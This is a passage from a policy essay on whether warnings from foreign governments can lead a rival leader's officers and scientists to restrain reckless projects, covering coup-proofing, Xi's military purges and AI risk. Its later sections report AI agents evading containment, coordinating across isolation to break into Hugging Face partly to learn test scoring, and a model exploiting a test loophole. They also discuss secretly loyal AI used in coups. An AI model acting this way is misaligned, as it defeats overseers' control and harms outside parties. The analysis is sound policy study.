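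Li had reason to doubt Milley's assurance, because a loyal general whose president was planning an attack would have said the same thing. But he also had some reason to trust Milley, since the two had spoken twice before and agreed to speak every quarter, and he could check whether American forces were preparing for war. A promise of advance warning would have been much more convincing, because Li could then have taken silence as a sign that no attack was coming, but it would also have betrayed Milley's own side. Any insider who vouches for his leader to a foreign government faces the same trade-off between credibility and loyalty.

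The last entry in Milley's timeline is for 30 January, when reports indicated that the Chinese military was lowering its readiness. The calls may have helped, but by then Joe Biden had been president for ten days and the election that had worried the Chinese was over.

On 8 January the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, also called Milley to ask whether Trump could launch nuclear weapons. Milley explained that only the president can authorise a launch, but that the president does not launch the weapons alone. Afterwards Milley went over the procedures with his staff. He told the senators that he had never tried to change the process or put himself in the chain of command.

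Milley said he made the calls to China with the knowledge of his civilian superiors, and the first on a direct instruction. Some members of Congress demanded his dismissal when *Peril* came out, although Biden expressed great confidence in him, according to OPB's *Milley defends calls to Chinese as effort to avoid conflict* (2021). In 2023 Trump wrote that in earlier times the punishment for such an act would have been death. Biden preemptively pardoned Milley on his last day in office, and the new administration withdrew Milley's security detail.

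### "The Longer Telegram" and the rallying objection

Three weeks after Milley's second call to Li, the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, published *The Longer Telegram*. Its anonymous author, a former senior official, named it after the diplomat George Kennan's 1946 telegram on the weaknesses of the Soviet system. The author urged Washington to build its China policy around the "fault lines" between Xi and the rest of the Communist Party's elite.

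On this account, many senior party members resent Xi's demands for loyalty and fear for their lives and their families' livelihoods. They complain that he has damaged the private sector, made too many enemies too quickly and antagonised the United States unnecessarily. The author therefore argues that American policy should make Xi's course harmful enough that the elite conclude China is better off within the existing international order. The goal is to return China to its path before 2013, with or without Xi. The author admits that nobody knows whether the discontented members can unite, or whether Xi's successor might be even more nationalist.

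The paper also states the *rallying objection*, that foreign pressure unites a country's elite behind its leader, but applies it only to attacks on the party as a whole. Calls to overthrow the party would help Xi, because its 91 million members would unite to save themselves. The paper gives two examples of American mistakes. The trade war of 2018–2020 let Xi blame a slowing economy on American hostility. And when the coronavirus broke out in Wuhan and the Chinese public was furious with its own government, the American commerce secretary said the outbreak would help bring jobs back to North America.

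In theory, singling out Xi should avoid this because it implies that everyone else could keep their posts without him. In the earlier table of risk thresholds, that moves an officer towards caution. But Washington cannot decide whom a new Chinese leader would keep, and the paper notes that some members of the Trump administration wanted to overthrow the whole party. An official in Beijing would have to trust that this goal would never again have support in Washington.

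Critics questioned whether anybody could tell the two policies apart. The South China Morning Post's *The Longer Telegram is short-sighted* treats the Telegram as an agenda of regime change and containment, although its author rejects both containment and calls for the party's overthrow. A party official could easily read it the same way.

Others disputed the division itself. The Dispatch's *Xi Jinping’s Rise Is No Historical Accident* (2021) argues that the author misunderstood the party's quest for power. The Asia Society's *2022, Xi Jinping’s Annus Horribilis* (2022) argues that Xi's colleagues and mentors "hired" him to take forceful charge and were not tricked, and it doubts that he faces powerful opponents. On that view, much of what Washington dislikes is the party's own policy, which the elite would defend without being rallied. In October 2022 Xi took a third term and filled the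 top leadership with allies. A later Jamestown Foundation analysis describes his military and security apparatus as "visibly fractured and contested", though he keeps his formal authority. His purges have since reached his most senior general, Zhang Youxia, but these fractures don't necessarily mean that the elite is cautious.

Foreign pressure on a leader can rally officials around him without making them like him more. Those who would fall with him have reason to defend him when the pressure makes his fall more likely. Even officials who could survive without him have trouble speaking out, because once a foreign government has announced that it is looking for the leader's critics, anyone who criticises him looks like its agent. CIA videos inviting Chinese officials to make contact strengthen that suspicion. The more an official agrees with the foreign message, the more loudly he has to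 deny it. *The Longer Telegram* warns that dramatic proclamations can defeat a strategy by revealing too much, yet it is itself a published plan for exploiting divisions around a named leader.

The paper caused no visible rally in Beijing. NBC Los Angeles reported that state media barely discussed it and that the foreign ministry dismissed such comments as rumours and conspiracy theories. The evidence that foreign pressure rallies people around their leader is stronger for the public than for elites. Putin's approval rating rose from 71% to 83% between February and March 2022, according to the independent Levada Center. But when officials praise a leader under foreign pressure, outsiders can't tell whether they support him or fear him. The difference may not matter much to a foreign government that needs those officials to act.

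Kleist's two requests in 1938 suggest how to limit the damage. He wanted Britain to commit to fighting if Hitler invaded, and to make a speech appealing to Germans. Vansittart's objection applied to the speech. A commitment to fight would have made Hitler's plan riskier without mentioning the generals, and they could have cited it without admitting that they had asked for it.

A foreign government can find an American president's critics much more easily than Xi's. *The Longer Telegram* says the Chinese party already has separate strategies for American companies, state governments, Congress and universities. In a follow-up, *Why ‘The Longer Telegram’ triggered such a fierce, global China debate*, the Atlantic Council called America's political divisions "painfully-transparent". Beijing would not need spies to learn which American generals or AI researchers think their president is taking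 too great a risk. If it praised them by name, their opponents at home could accuse them of working for China, as Milley's opponents accused him after he made a call to calm Beijing down.

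## How leaders guard against a split

A leader who expects foreigners to court his officers and scientists can act first. Political scientists use the term *coup-proofing* for measures that make it hard for insiders to act together, such as purges, rival armed forces and surveillance. Quinlivan's *Coup-proofing* describes how the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria relied on people with special loyalties to them, built second armies beside the regular ones, set up internal security agencies, and gave both enough money. A leader can also control which foreigners his insiders meet.

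### Purges, rival forces and surveillance

Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that a leader purges his officers when they are temporarily weak rather than when he is most afraid of them, because strong officers would respond with a coup. In Uganda in 1971, President Obote tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin, and Amin overthrew him. In Pakistan in 1999, Prime Minister Sharif dismissed General Musharraf and lost power within hours.

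Her model has two periods. A coup would succeed with probability *p*₁ in the first and *p*₂ in the second, unless the leader weakens the officers in between. If he purges them with effort *c*, their chance in the second period drops to *p*₂/(1 + *c*). The purge takes time to work, since dismissed officers still have friends in the army, so they could strike at once with their first-period strength. If *p*₁ is lower than *p*₂ and purging is cheap enough, the leader's best choice is

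*c* = *p*₂/*p*₁ − 1.

Suppose a coup would have a 20% chance of success this year and a 50% chance next year. The leader then chooses *c* = 1.5, which cuts next year's chance to 20%. The officers are no worse off waiting than striking now, so they put up with the purge.

Sudduth collected data on military purges under 438 leaders of 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003, and found strong support for the theory. Leaders who had just taken power in a coup often purged the men who had helped them, at a time when few officers wanted another coup.

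A slow foreign campaign to win over a rival's officers can therefore provoke a purge. If the leader expects the campaign to make the officers bolder in a year or two, *p*₂ rises while *p*₁ stays the same, and a purge becomes worthwhile. Outsiders may also misread the purge, since a large one can mean that the leader feels safe enough to carry it out.

The leader is also likely to purge the insiders a foreign government most wants to reach. In *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, Goldring and Matthews (2021) found that dictators are more likely to purge the first generation of a regime's elite, who have stronger bargaining positions and better connections to other insiders.

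Rival forces, such as presidential guards or militarised police, work differently. According to Hamilton College's *De Bruin Publishes on Preventing Coups d’état*, Erica De Bruin found that balancing the army with such forces makes coups less likely to succeed, mainly because it gives some soldiers a reason to resist a coup, but does not reduce the number of attempts. If two of the ten insiders in the earlier coup example command guards and will never join, a plotter must think each of the remaining seven is about 77% likely to join, up from 64%.

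The guards also cause trouble for the leader. In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), De Bruin says that they can breed resentment that provokes a coup, and can make a coup attempt more likely to turn into civil war. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which uses data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, concludes that such measures give rulers more time but leave the risk of a coup high. These risks should worry a foreign government that hopes for a quiet change of leader, especially if the leader's country has nuclear weapons or a dangerous AI system.

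Surveillance can expose plotters while they are still sounding each other out. If each conversation has a 3% chance of reaching the leader, a plot that needs ten conversations has about a 74% chance of staying secret, and one that needs a hundred has about a 5% chance. Khrushchev's opponents largely escaped this danger because the head of the KGB was one of them.

### The selection problem

A foreign government usually thinks of appealing to insiders after it sees a leader take an alarming risk. By then, the insiders who would have objected may be gone. Suppose that, out of 100 leaders, half have strong, cautious insiders and half have removed them. If 10% of the first group and 40% of the second start a reckless project, only 5 of the 25 reckless leaders still have insiders who could restrain them, compared with half of all the leaders.

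The numbers are invented, but they fit Weeks's finding that personalist rulers start more disputes than civilian party regimes. Democracies have a milder version of the problem. In February 2025 President Trump dismissed General Charles Q. Brown, Milley's successor as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and several other senior officers. He was entitled to do so, and the dismissals do not show that he wanted to take military risks, but they remind the remaining officers that he can replace them.

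The fear that makes a leader gamble can also make him want worse advisers. Egorov and Sonin (2023), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, model a leader who does not know whether he is in danger in a given period and relies on an adviser to tell him when to take a burdensome precaution. A competent adviser recognises real danger, while a poor one also raises the alarm in many periods when the leader is safe. Either can betray the leader by assuring him that all is well. If the danger is real, the leader falls and the challenger rewards the adviser, but if the leader was safe all along, he survives and punishes the adviser.

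An example based on their formulas shows why an incompetent adviser can appeal to a leader. Suppose the leader is in danger one time in five, and an adviser earns 1 by staying loyal and loses 4 if he betrays the leader and fails. An adviser who is never wrong will betray the leader for any reward above 1. If an adviser raises a false alarm in a quarter of the safe periods, his alarms are right only half the time, so he needs more than 6. An adviser who cannot tell danger from safety gives useless advice, but he is very hard to bribe because he needs more than 21.

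Repression strengthens the effect. A leader who represses his opponents faces fewer challenges, but a challenger who beats him has more reason to lock him up. The leader therefore has more to lose, cares more about loyalty, appoints worse advisers and makes worse decisions. Egorov and Sonin propose this to explain why dictators with councils, experts and career officials still make disastrous choices. Examples such as Hitler, Galtieri and Putin illustrate their theory but do not test it. Egorov and Sonin also acknowledge exceptions, such as Franco, who brought in competent reformers late in his rule.

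So the leader becomes safer but gets bad advice and usually a weaker army. This ought to make him hesitate, but a gamble on AI may be unusual because it depends much more on engineers and computing power than on generals. He could purge the army and leave the laboratories alone. He might even want the AI more, to make up for the army he has damaged.

### The emptying of China's Central Military Commission

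The Central Military Commission commands China's armed forces. In 2022 it had seven members, the party leader Xi Jinping and six generals. By the end of January 2026 only Xi and one general were still in place:

| Member | What happened |
|---|---|
| Li Shangfu, defence minister | Lost his post in 2023 |
| Miao Hua, head of political work | Suspended in 2024, removed in June 2025, expelled from the party that October |
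| He Weidong, vice-chairman | Vanished from public view in March 2025, expelled in October |
| Zhang Youxia, senior vice-chairman | Under investigation from 24 January 2026, expelled in September |
| Liu Zhenli, chief of the Joint Staff Department | Under investigation from 24 January 2026, expelled in September |
| Zhang Shengmin, head of military discipline | Promoted to vice-chairman in October 2025 and to the Politburo in October 2026 |

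He Weidong was the first serving vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission known to have been expelled from both the party and the army, according to CNA's *China names new Central Military Commission vice chair*. His replacement, Zhang Shengmin, had run the investigations that brought down dozens of senior officers. Fravel notes in *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military* that Zhang's career has been in discipline and personnel, not operations or training.

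The purge went far below the commission. A database kept by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, covers 47 officers who were full generals in 2022 or became generals later, and lists 41 of them as purged or potentially purged by 20 February 2026 (CSIS, 2026). The word "potentially" matters because many of the officers in the database have only disappeared from view. According to the American broadcaster KEYT, the institute found that the party had officially purged 36 generals and lieutenant generals since 2022, and that another 65 officers were missing or potentially purged.

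Zhang Youxia's fall surprised people most. *What’s Behind Xi Jinping’s Purges?* (Mansoori, 2026) describes a man whose background and record should have protected him. His father was a senior commander in the revolution, his family had long ties to Xi's, he had fought in Vietnam in 1979, and Xi had kept him on past retirement age. He had also helped investigate other generals. An outsider looking for a senior officer with enough standing to tell Xi he was wrong would probably have chosen Zhang.

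Nobody outside the leadership knows why Xi removed Zhang. Mansoori thinks that Zhang had too much independent influence, and that his experience of war may have given him doubts about fighting over Taiwan. That would make him the kind of cautious general the strategy is aimed at, but the doubts are a guess. On the day the investigation became public, official media accused Zhang and Liu of trampling on the system that gives the commission's chairman final authority, which Mansoori reads as a charge of not submitting to Xi. In September, Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) added that they had formed "self-serving cliques", been disloyal to the party and taken huge bribes for promotions. Ruberry (2026), in *Xi purges top generals for 'disloyalty'*, reports that observers saw the charge of forming cliques as unprecedented. Some or all of the charges may be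 true, but an investigator would have difficulty telling officers who were forming a clique from officers who were privately discussing whether their leader was reckless.

The Times of Israel's *China's top general accused of leaking nuclear weapons secrets to US* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Zhang was also accused of passing technical data on China's nuclear weapons to the United States. The newspaper's sources were people familiar with a briefing for top officers on 24 January. The accusation remains unproven, and some of the evidence came from Gu Jun, a former head of the state nuclear company who was himself under investigation.

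There are good reasons to doubt this. Quillette's *The Fall of Zhang Youxia* (2026) cites Neil Thomas of the Asia Society, who asked how Zhang could have done it when the state monitors his communications and others attend all his meetings. It also quotes the activist Zhou Fengsuo, who wrote that the story "reads more like disinformation than genuine reporting" and fits an old habit of accusing rivals of colluding with foreigners. Bishop (2026), in *Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli case*, accepts that officials may have heard the accusation at a briefing, but warns that the party's internal story is not always true. The charges Xinhua published in September do not mention a leak, which counts slightly against the story, though a government might well keep such a leak secret.

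If the briefing took place as reported, it affected the officers in the room whether or not Zhang was guilty. They learned that the party could accuse its second most powerful soldier of working for the Americans, and they had to think about their own legitimate contacts. Zhang had met President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, in Beijing in August 2024. Liu held the post that General Li Zuocheng had held when Milley called him, so an American chairman trying to repeat those calls in early 2026 would have found his counterpart under investigation.

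At the end of October 2026 the Central Committee met and confirmed the expulsions. Thomas estimates in NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026) that 74% of members attended, the lowest rate since Mao. ABC Color's *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi* (2026) notes that not every absent member was necessarily under investigation, and that the meeting announced nobody to fill the commission's empty seats. Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?* reports that the party also punished Liu Jianchao, who used to run the department that handles its relations with foreign parties, but does not connect his punishment with that work.

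It is unclear how much the purges have weakened the army. CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military* (2026) says they raise serious questions about its readiness. Analysts in CNA's *Fall of the 'Fujian clique'* (2025) did not expect them to harm operations or modernisation, but they spoke before Zhang and Liu fell. At the October meeting, observers spotted officers with unannounced appointments wearing the insignia of regional commands, according to UA.News' *Likely new military command chiefs spotted at China’s plenum*. These officers may be only acting commanders, who have little reason to report bad news if they want the permanent job.

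The purge has not given Xi perfect obedience. ABC Color reports that he complained, in a speech published in October, that officials ignored some directives or misapplied them. Some of this may be deliberate delay and some may be incompetence.

Nothing links the purge to AI, and Xi may not want to gamble on the technology. The purge matters to the strategy because it shows how few senior officers could object if he did.

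### The CIA's video and the problem of looking like a recruit

In February 2026, about three weeks after the Zhang announcement, the CIA published a Chinese-language video aimed at military officers. The main character is a disillusioned officer who has watched his leaders get rid of anyone capable enough to worry them, and the video encourages viewers to contact the agency. China's foreign ministry replied that the country would take all necessary measures against infiltration and sabotage by hostile foreign forces. The CIA had made similar videos for civilian officials in 2025.

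This is sensible for an intelligence agency, because a purge creates frightened and resentful officers and the agency needs only a few of them. But a government that wants to warn insiders about a dangerous project needs many of them to listen and to talk openly with each other, and the video makes that harder. A recruiter and an honest scientist might both begin by telling a Chinese officer that his leaders are endangering the country and that he is sensible enough to see it. Neither the officer nor his own security service can easily tell which of them he is talking to, and the service has no reason to give him the benefit of the doubt.

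A security official decides whether a Chinese researcher may attend a meeting with Americans. If the meeting turns out to be a recruitment attempt, the official may lose his career. If he blocks a harmless meeting, hardly anyone will notice. If the first mistake is fifty times as bad for him as the second, he should refuse permission whenever he thinks the chance of recruitment is above about 2%. A public recruitment campaign can easily raise his estimate above 2%, even if no American scientist has anything to do with it.

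China has given such officials more to decide. For years, prominent university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state firms have needed permission to travel. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that the government had extended this requirement to leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. The authorities choose people by their importance to the country as well as by rank or employer, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Some engineers previously had to report their trips but didn't need approval. In September, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), officials began telling certain AI and chip executives that their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. Both articles rely on unnamed sources, and it is unclear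 how many people the rules cover.

The apparent purpose is to keep technology and talent in China. The government was alarmed when the American company Meta bought Manus, an AI firm that had started in China and moved to Singapore, and ordered Meta to undo the purchase. But a rule meant to stop engineers from leaving also lets the state decide who hears foreign warnings, as the Soviet authorities could in Millionshchikov's time. A researcher whose family needs separate permission also has more to lose by saying something indiscreet abroad.

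The permits do have one advantage for a foreign government, because officials may take seriously what an approved traveller reports when he comes home. Pugwash had the same advantage.

The United States restricts contact too. Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China without special clearance. In 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organisations that support China's military programmes. Under its China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department prosecuted several academics over undisclosed Chinese links. Prosecutors had the MIT engineer Gang Chen arrested in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. When the two countries renewed their science agreement in December 2024, Washington limited it to basic research and left out critical and emerging technologies.

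American officials had real cases of theft and espionage to worry about, as Chinese officials do. Still, an American AI researcher who brings home a Chinese colleague's warning has to explain where he got it. If a Chinese agency had published a video inviting American officers to make contact because their president was reckless, he would be in a much worse position.

### When AI replaces the supporters

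Leaders take all of these precautions because they need people who could turn on them. AI might reduce that need. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) notes that a government cannot treat its soldiers and police too badly, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. If machines do more of the work of soldiers and police, that check weakens. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a state in which AI that obeys a dictator performs the key functions.

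*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about this danger. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises their argument that somebody could build AI systems that are secretly loyal to one person or a small group. Such systems would appear to serve the law while pursuing their masters' interests, and a few of them could be copied into an entire workforce. Davidson and his co-authors think the leaders of AI projects are the greatest danger, particularly where they have replaced their employees with loyal AI. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) similarly argues that a traditional coup needs many human conspirators, while one run with advanced AI might need only an executive and a few trusted researchers.

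In selectorate theory, this amounts to a smaller winning coalition. A leader who needed a thousand supporters and now needs a hundred can drop the other nine hundred. Those nine hundred would lose their places if the project worked perfectly, which gives them a reason to oppose it apart from the risk of losing control of it.

The earlier table of risk thresholds assumed that victory was worth 1 to every officer. Suppose instead that each officer has an even chance of being discarded after the victory, with a pension worth 0.4. Victory is then worth 0.7 to him on average, and he accepts the gamble only if the risk of catastrophe is below 1 − *v*/0.7, where *v* is again the value to him of going without it:

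| Chance of keeping his post if the leader falls | Highest risk he accepts if victory keeps him in his post | Highest risk he accepts if victory may make him dispensable |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 61% |
| 50% | 41.5% | 16% |
| 80% | 22.6% | None |
| 100% | 10% | None |

The two officers with the best prospects would now oppose the project even if it were perfectly safe, because the threat of being replaced gives them a stronger private reason to resist than the risk of losing control of AI. They also need less persuading that the threat is real, since an officer who doubts every forecast about runaway AI can still see drones doing his regiment's work.

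The leader could promise to keep everybody, but the promise would mean little once he no longer needed them. Sudduth's model suggests that they should therefore act early, for example if a coup has a 20% chance of success today but will have only a 5% chance once the security forces are automated.

Several things could prevent this. An officer who might be among the hundred the leader keeps has a reason to prove his loyalty, and whoever complains first will probably be removed before the others. In the model, a plot has an 80% chance of failing, and plotters who fail merely get nothing, but real plotters who fail often die. The leader can also automate in stages, starting with clerks and border guards and leaving the generals until last. Each group might object only when its own turn came, when the groups before it had already lost the power to help.

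The leader needs the scientists building the system more than ever until it works. After that, he may not need them at all if the system can also do their research. Some of them probably understand this better than any general does, but to act on it they would have to give up the years when they are most valued.

A foreign government could point all this out, but unlike a neutral warning about an accident, telling a general that his leader plans to discard him is close to incitement, and the leader would treat it that way. It would be safer for the general's own colleagues to make the argument, and they can see what the machines are replacing without foreign help.

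## Whether insiders would believe a warning about losing control of AI

An officer can see drones taking over his regiment's work, but nobody can show him an AI system that has permanently escaped human control, so he has to rely on what others tell him about that danger. If they work for a rival state, he will wonder what they gain by warning him.

### A warning from an interested party

A state that wants its rival to slow down would call the rival's project dangerous whether or not it was. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how little such a warning should count:

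odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of hearing the evidence if the danger is real ÷ chance of hearing it if it is not).

The numbers in the examples that follow are invented. Suppose an official thinks his leader's AI project has a 5% chance of ending in loss of control. The rival would send a warning 95% of the time if the danger is real and 80% of the time if it isn't, because it gains from a slowdown either way. These chances are nearly equal, so the warning should raise the official's estimate only to about 6%. Suppose his own scientists then report the same danger, which they would do 70% of the time if it is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. His estimate should then rise to about 30%.

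In the earlier table of risk thresholds, a risk estimate of 6% changes nobody's position. At 30%, the officer who is safe under any successor and the one with an 80% chance of keeping his post both oppose the project, but the officer with a 50% chance still goes along with the leader.

The foreign government gains little by repeating its warning, because the same motive produces every repetition. The official also learns nothing new from his own scientists if they are only passing on what they read in a foreign paper and haven't looked into the danger themselves. If they would stay silent 30% of the time when the danger is real and 90% of the time when it isn't, their silence should lower his estimate of the probability that it is real from 6% to about 2%. But if he knows they would be too frightened to speak whether or not the danger is real, he should ignore their silence and stay at 6%.

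In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI developer Anthropic, ran into this problem when he published an essay that called for a global slowdown in AI development but also warned against a Chinese lead and asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry replied by condemning "fearmongering", and a state newspaper called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Hall, Pan and Baptista report in *L'IA chinoise n'est pas assez performante pour détecter les risques* that Chinese researchers also argued that a slowdown would preserve the American lead.

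A Chinese official could reasonably distrust Amodei's warning, since an American executive might want the chip restrictions even if AI were perfectly safe. But Amodei was also asking his own company to slow down, which should make him somewhat more credible. Washington would be just as suspicious of a Chinese warning, because a state that is behind gains time to catch up if the leading state stops.

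### Why nuclear explosions were easier to believe in

Nobody can fully demonstrate a permanent loss of control over AI without causing one. By contrast, American scientists exploded the first atomic bomb in New Mexico in July 1945, and within a month two more had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so nobody had to take a physicist's word that the bomb worked. Soviet scientists overestimated the fallout when they warned their leaders in 1954, but they relied on measurements of real explosions.

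A closer parallel comes from before the first test. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion would ignite the nitrogen in the air and burn up the atmosphere. His colleagues could not safely test this either, but they understood the physics well enough to calculate that the reaction would lose heat too quickly to spread. AI developers have no comparable theory of how a system far more capable than today's would behave.

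Experts disagree about the risk. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Officials who would rather not worry could choose to believe the other 60%. Rendall and colleagues also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no concrete evidence or experience of it.

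This disagreement matters because it affects each official's initial estimate of the risk. After the foreign warning and the scientists' report in the example, an official who began at 1% should put the chance of losing control at about 8%, while one who began at 20% should put it at about 68%, even though both heard the same evidence and reasoned correctly. In the table, the first would let the project continue and the second would oppose it in almost any position.

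Foreigners can also detect nuclear explosions. In 1949 American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet test before Moscow had announced anything. An AI accident inside a laboratory leaves no such trace, so outsiders usually know only what the developer discloses.

Even a partial demonstration may come too late to help. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that concrete scenarios of military AI errors leading to war were still lacking, and that deadly mistakes would recur until a catastrophic one made everybody reconsider. People might also grow complacent if the first very capable AI systems behave well. Rendall and colleagues expect this, pointing out that states treat nuclear deterrence as permanently reliable because it has not failed yet.

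### The breach of Hugging Face

The best evidence so far comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It ran them as *agents*, AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents, without being told to, got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

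Two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research then investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to find out how the test was scored, and some did so after recognising that the attack was outside their task.

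An official in another country can be nearly certain that this happened. OpenAI had little reason to invent it, and the admission led state attorneys general to investigate. Hugging Face also disclosed the attack and used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to analyse the data. Global Times reported the model's role with some satisfaction in *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent*.

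The breach's implications for other projects are much less certain. Many people attribute it to a careless developer. OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards, and METR found that mistakes in the test had made many of the agents' tasks impossible. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an OpenAI team saw models reaching the internet in late May, that testing continued after a June alert, and that the company's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that OpenAI missed several warnings. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

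If that is the whole explanation, the remedy is better management, and an official can tell himself that his own country's engineers would be more careful. OpenAI's description of the breach allows this reading. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* quotes the company calling it a "warning shot", but the same sentence refers to what agents can do "without proper safeguards".

Other people who studied the breach were more worried. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers did not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three investigators, speaking personally, called the breach a major warning shot that might be the last.

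The careless-developer explanation is also less reassuring than it seems, because a leader racing a rival rushes his laboratories, and companies miss warnings when they are in a hurry. Even if careful people could control a system, the people who actually build it may lose control of it.

By Bayes' rule, one breach should only slightly raise an official's estimate of the chance that very capable AI is hard to control. Suppose he starts at 6% and thinks such a breach would happen 60% of the time if very capable AI is hard to control, and 40% of the time if it isn't and the developer was just careless. His estimate should rise to about 9%. A second breach after the developer had strengthened its safeguards would be stronger evidence. If he expects one 80% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, his estimate should rise to about 20%. OpenAI did report another escape in September,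 in which an agent in training got past a restriction on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. A sceptic could still reply that OpenAI had not finished its repairs.

Many Chinese commentators saw the breach as a lesson about America in particular. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* describes state-led accounts promoting the hashtag "OpenAI lost control of its model" and celebrating the help from a Chinese model. A Chinese official who draws this lesson becomes more afraid of American AI but not of his own leader's project. He may even want the project more, as a defence.

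Some Chinese readers took a more technical interest. ChinaTalk also quotes Zhou Hongwei, a co-founder of the cybersecurity company Qihoo 360, who was most struck by the agents' persistence. He wrote that a human hacker gets tired or gives up after several hundred failures, but an agent can fail ten thousand times and succeed once. This is equally true of Chinese and American agents, and a warning about someone's own project needs observations of this sort.

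### What could make a warning credible

To be persuasive, evidence must be much more likely to appear if the danger is real than if it isn't. The table starts each time from the official who has heard only the foreign warning and puts the danger at 6%:

| What he learns next | Chance of this if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | His new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| His own scientists report the danger | 70% | 10% | 30% |
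| His own scientists are silent | 30% | 90% | 2% |
| A foreign developer has one breach | 60% | 40% | 9% |
| Foreign companies pause briefly | 50% | 40% | 7% |
| The foreign state halts its own project for a long time, and he can check | 30% | 5% | 27% |

A foreign government can help most with the first row by supplying tests that the recipient can repeat. For example, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), the American company Frontier Security found that Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in its test environment. Moonshot has published the model for anyone to download, so a Chinese laboratory could rerun the test without trusting the Americans. The article also mentions a paper co-written by Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy".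 An official in Beijing has no reason to suspect Liang of wanting to hold China back.

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the Hugging Face breach, because the model that mainly drove it is for internal use only. The company could share the test, but it measures how well a system breaks into computers, so recipients could also learn from it how to do that.

Repeatable tests also answer only narrow questions, as the seismic recordings did in 1986. A test of Kimi K3 shows that one model misbehaves under certain conditions, but officials still have to guess how future systems will behave.

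*Published incident reports* are easier to produce, but their value depends heavily on who wrote them and under what terms. METR was unusually frank about its terms. It took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000. Its investigators spent six days at the company. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could remove confidential information, though METR wrote that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted. There was so much material that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They also admitted that while editing they worried a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in.

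These admissions should make a foreign reader trust the report more, but they also give him reasons to discount it. One commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wanted such investigations to have the same access and editorial independence as American air-crash investigations. On the day of publication, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) already discussed what OpenAI had not disclosed.

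A better investigation could address the dispute about careless developers. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably remove the cause. Such an investigation could take weeks or months. Foreign officials would have good reason to relax if the investigators found a specific mistake and the fix worked, but good reason to worry if several competent teams could not find the cause.

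OpenAI and METR both published their reports in Chinese as well as English, but no Chinese scientist took part in either. Joint scientific assessments would change that, and Chinese officials would hear the conclusion from their own scientists. In September, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed that American officials begin talks with a technical briefing on the breach and take questions from the Chinese. It quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who thinks that "a huge way to influence China is just to honestly show what we're observing".

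Such an assessment counts as a report from his own scientists only if they were free to disagree. If both governments choose the signatories and edit the text, the official cannot tell whether his scientists believed what they signed or were following orders. A text that everyone must accept also tends to leave out the most alarming claims. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials announced plans in late September for an incident line between the two countries. A line would deliver a warning faster, but the person answering would still have to decide whether to believe it.

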